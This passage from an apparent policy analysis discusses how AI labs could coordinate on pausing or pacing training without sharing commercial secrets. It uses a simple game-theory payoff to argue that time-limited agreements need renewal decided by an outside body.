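Labs can share warnings or adopt common tests while keeping their prices, customers, costs and strategy to themselves, as Mondaq advises. A private pacing agreement would require them to reveal commercial plans to each other, because they would be agreeing on training budgets and release dates. They could instead give those plans in confidence to a regulator that applied a published rule to each lab separately.

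**Expiry dates.** Felstead wants any permission to pause to be limited in time, so that the labs have to justify it again. But in the final months before a fixed end date, a lab has no later cooperation to lose by racing, unless it expects renewal. In the low-risk game, a lab gains 5 by racing just before the agreement expires. If the agreement would otherwise have been renewed for one more term, the lab loses 8 in that term because its rival races too. It therefore keeps its promise only if it thinks the chance of renewal is above 62.5%. A lower chance would be enough if it expected several more terms.

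Renewal has to be possible, then, but the members should not control it. Labs that wanted the limit for its profits would vote to renew it every time, and so might labs that were sincerely worried about safety. The labs' motives would matter less if an outside body decided based on evidence of whether the safeguards now work. An exemption for private cooperation could also lapse when a statute on the same subject took effect. This would fit Amodei's description of the exemption as a stopgap and partly answer Ferguson's objection to granting both at once.
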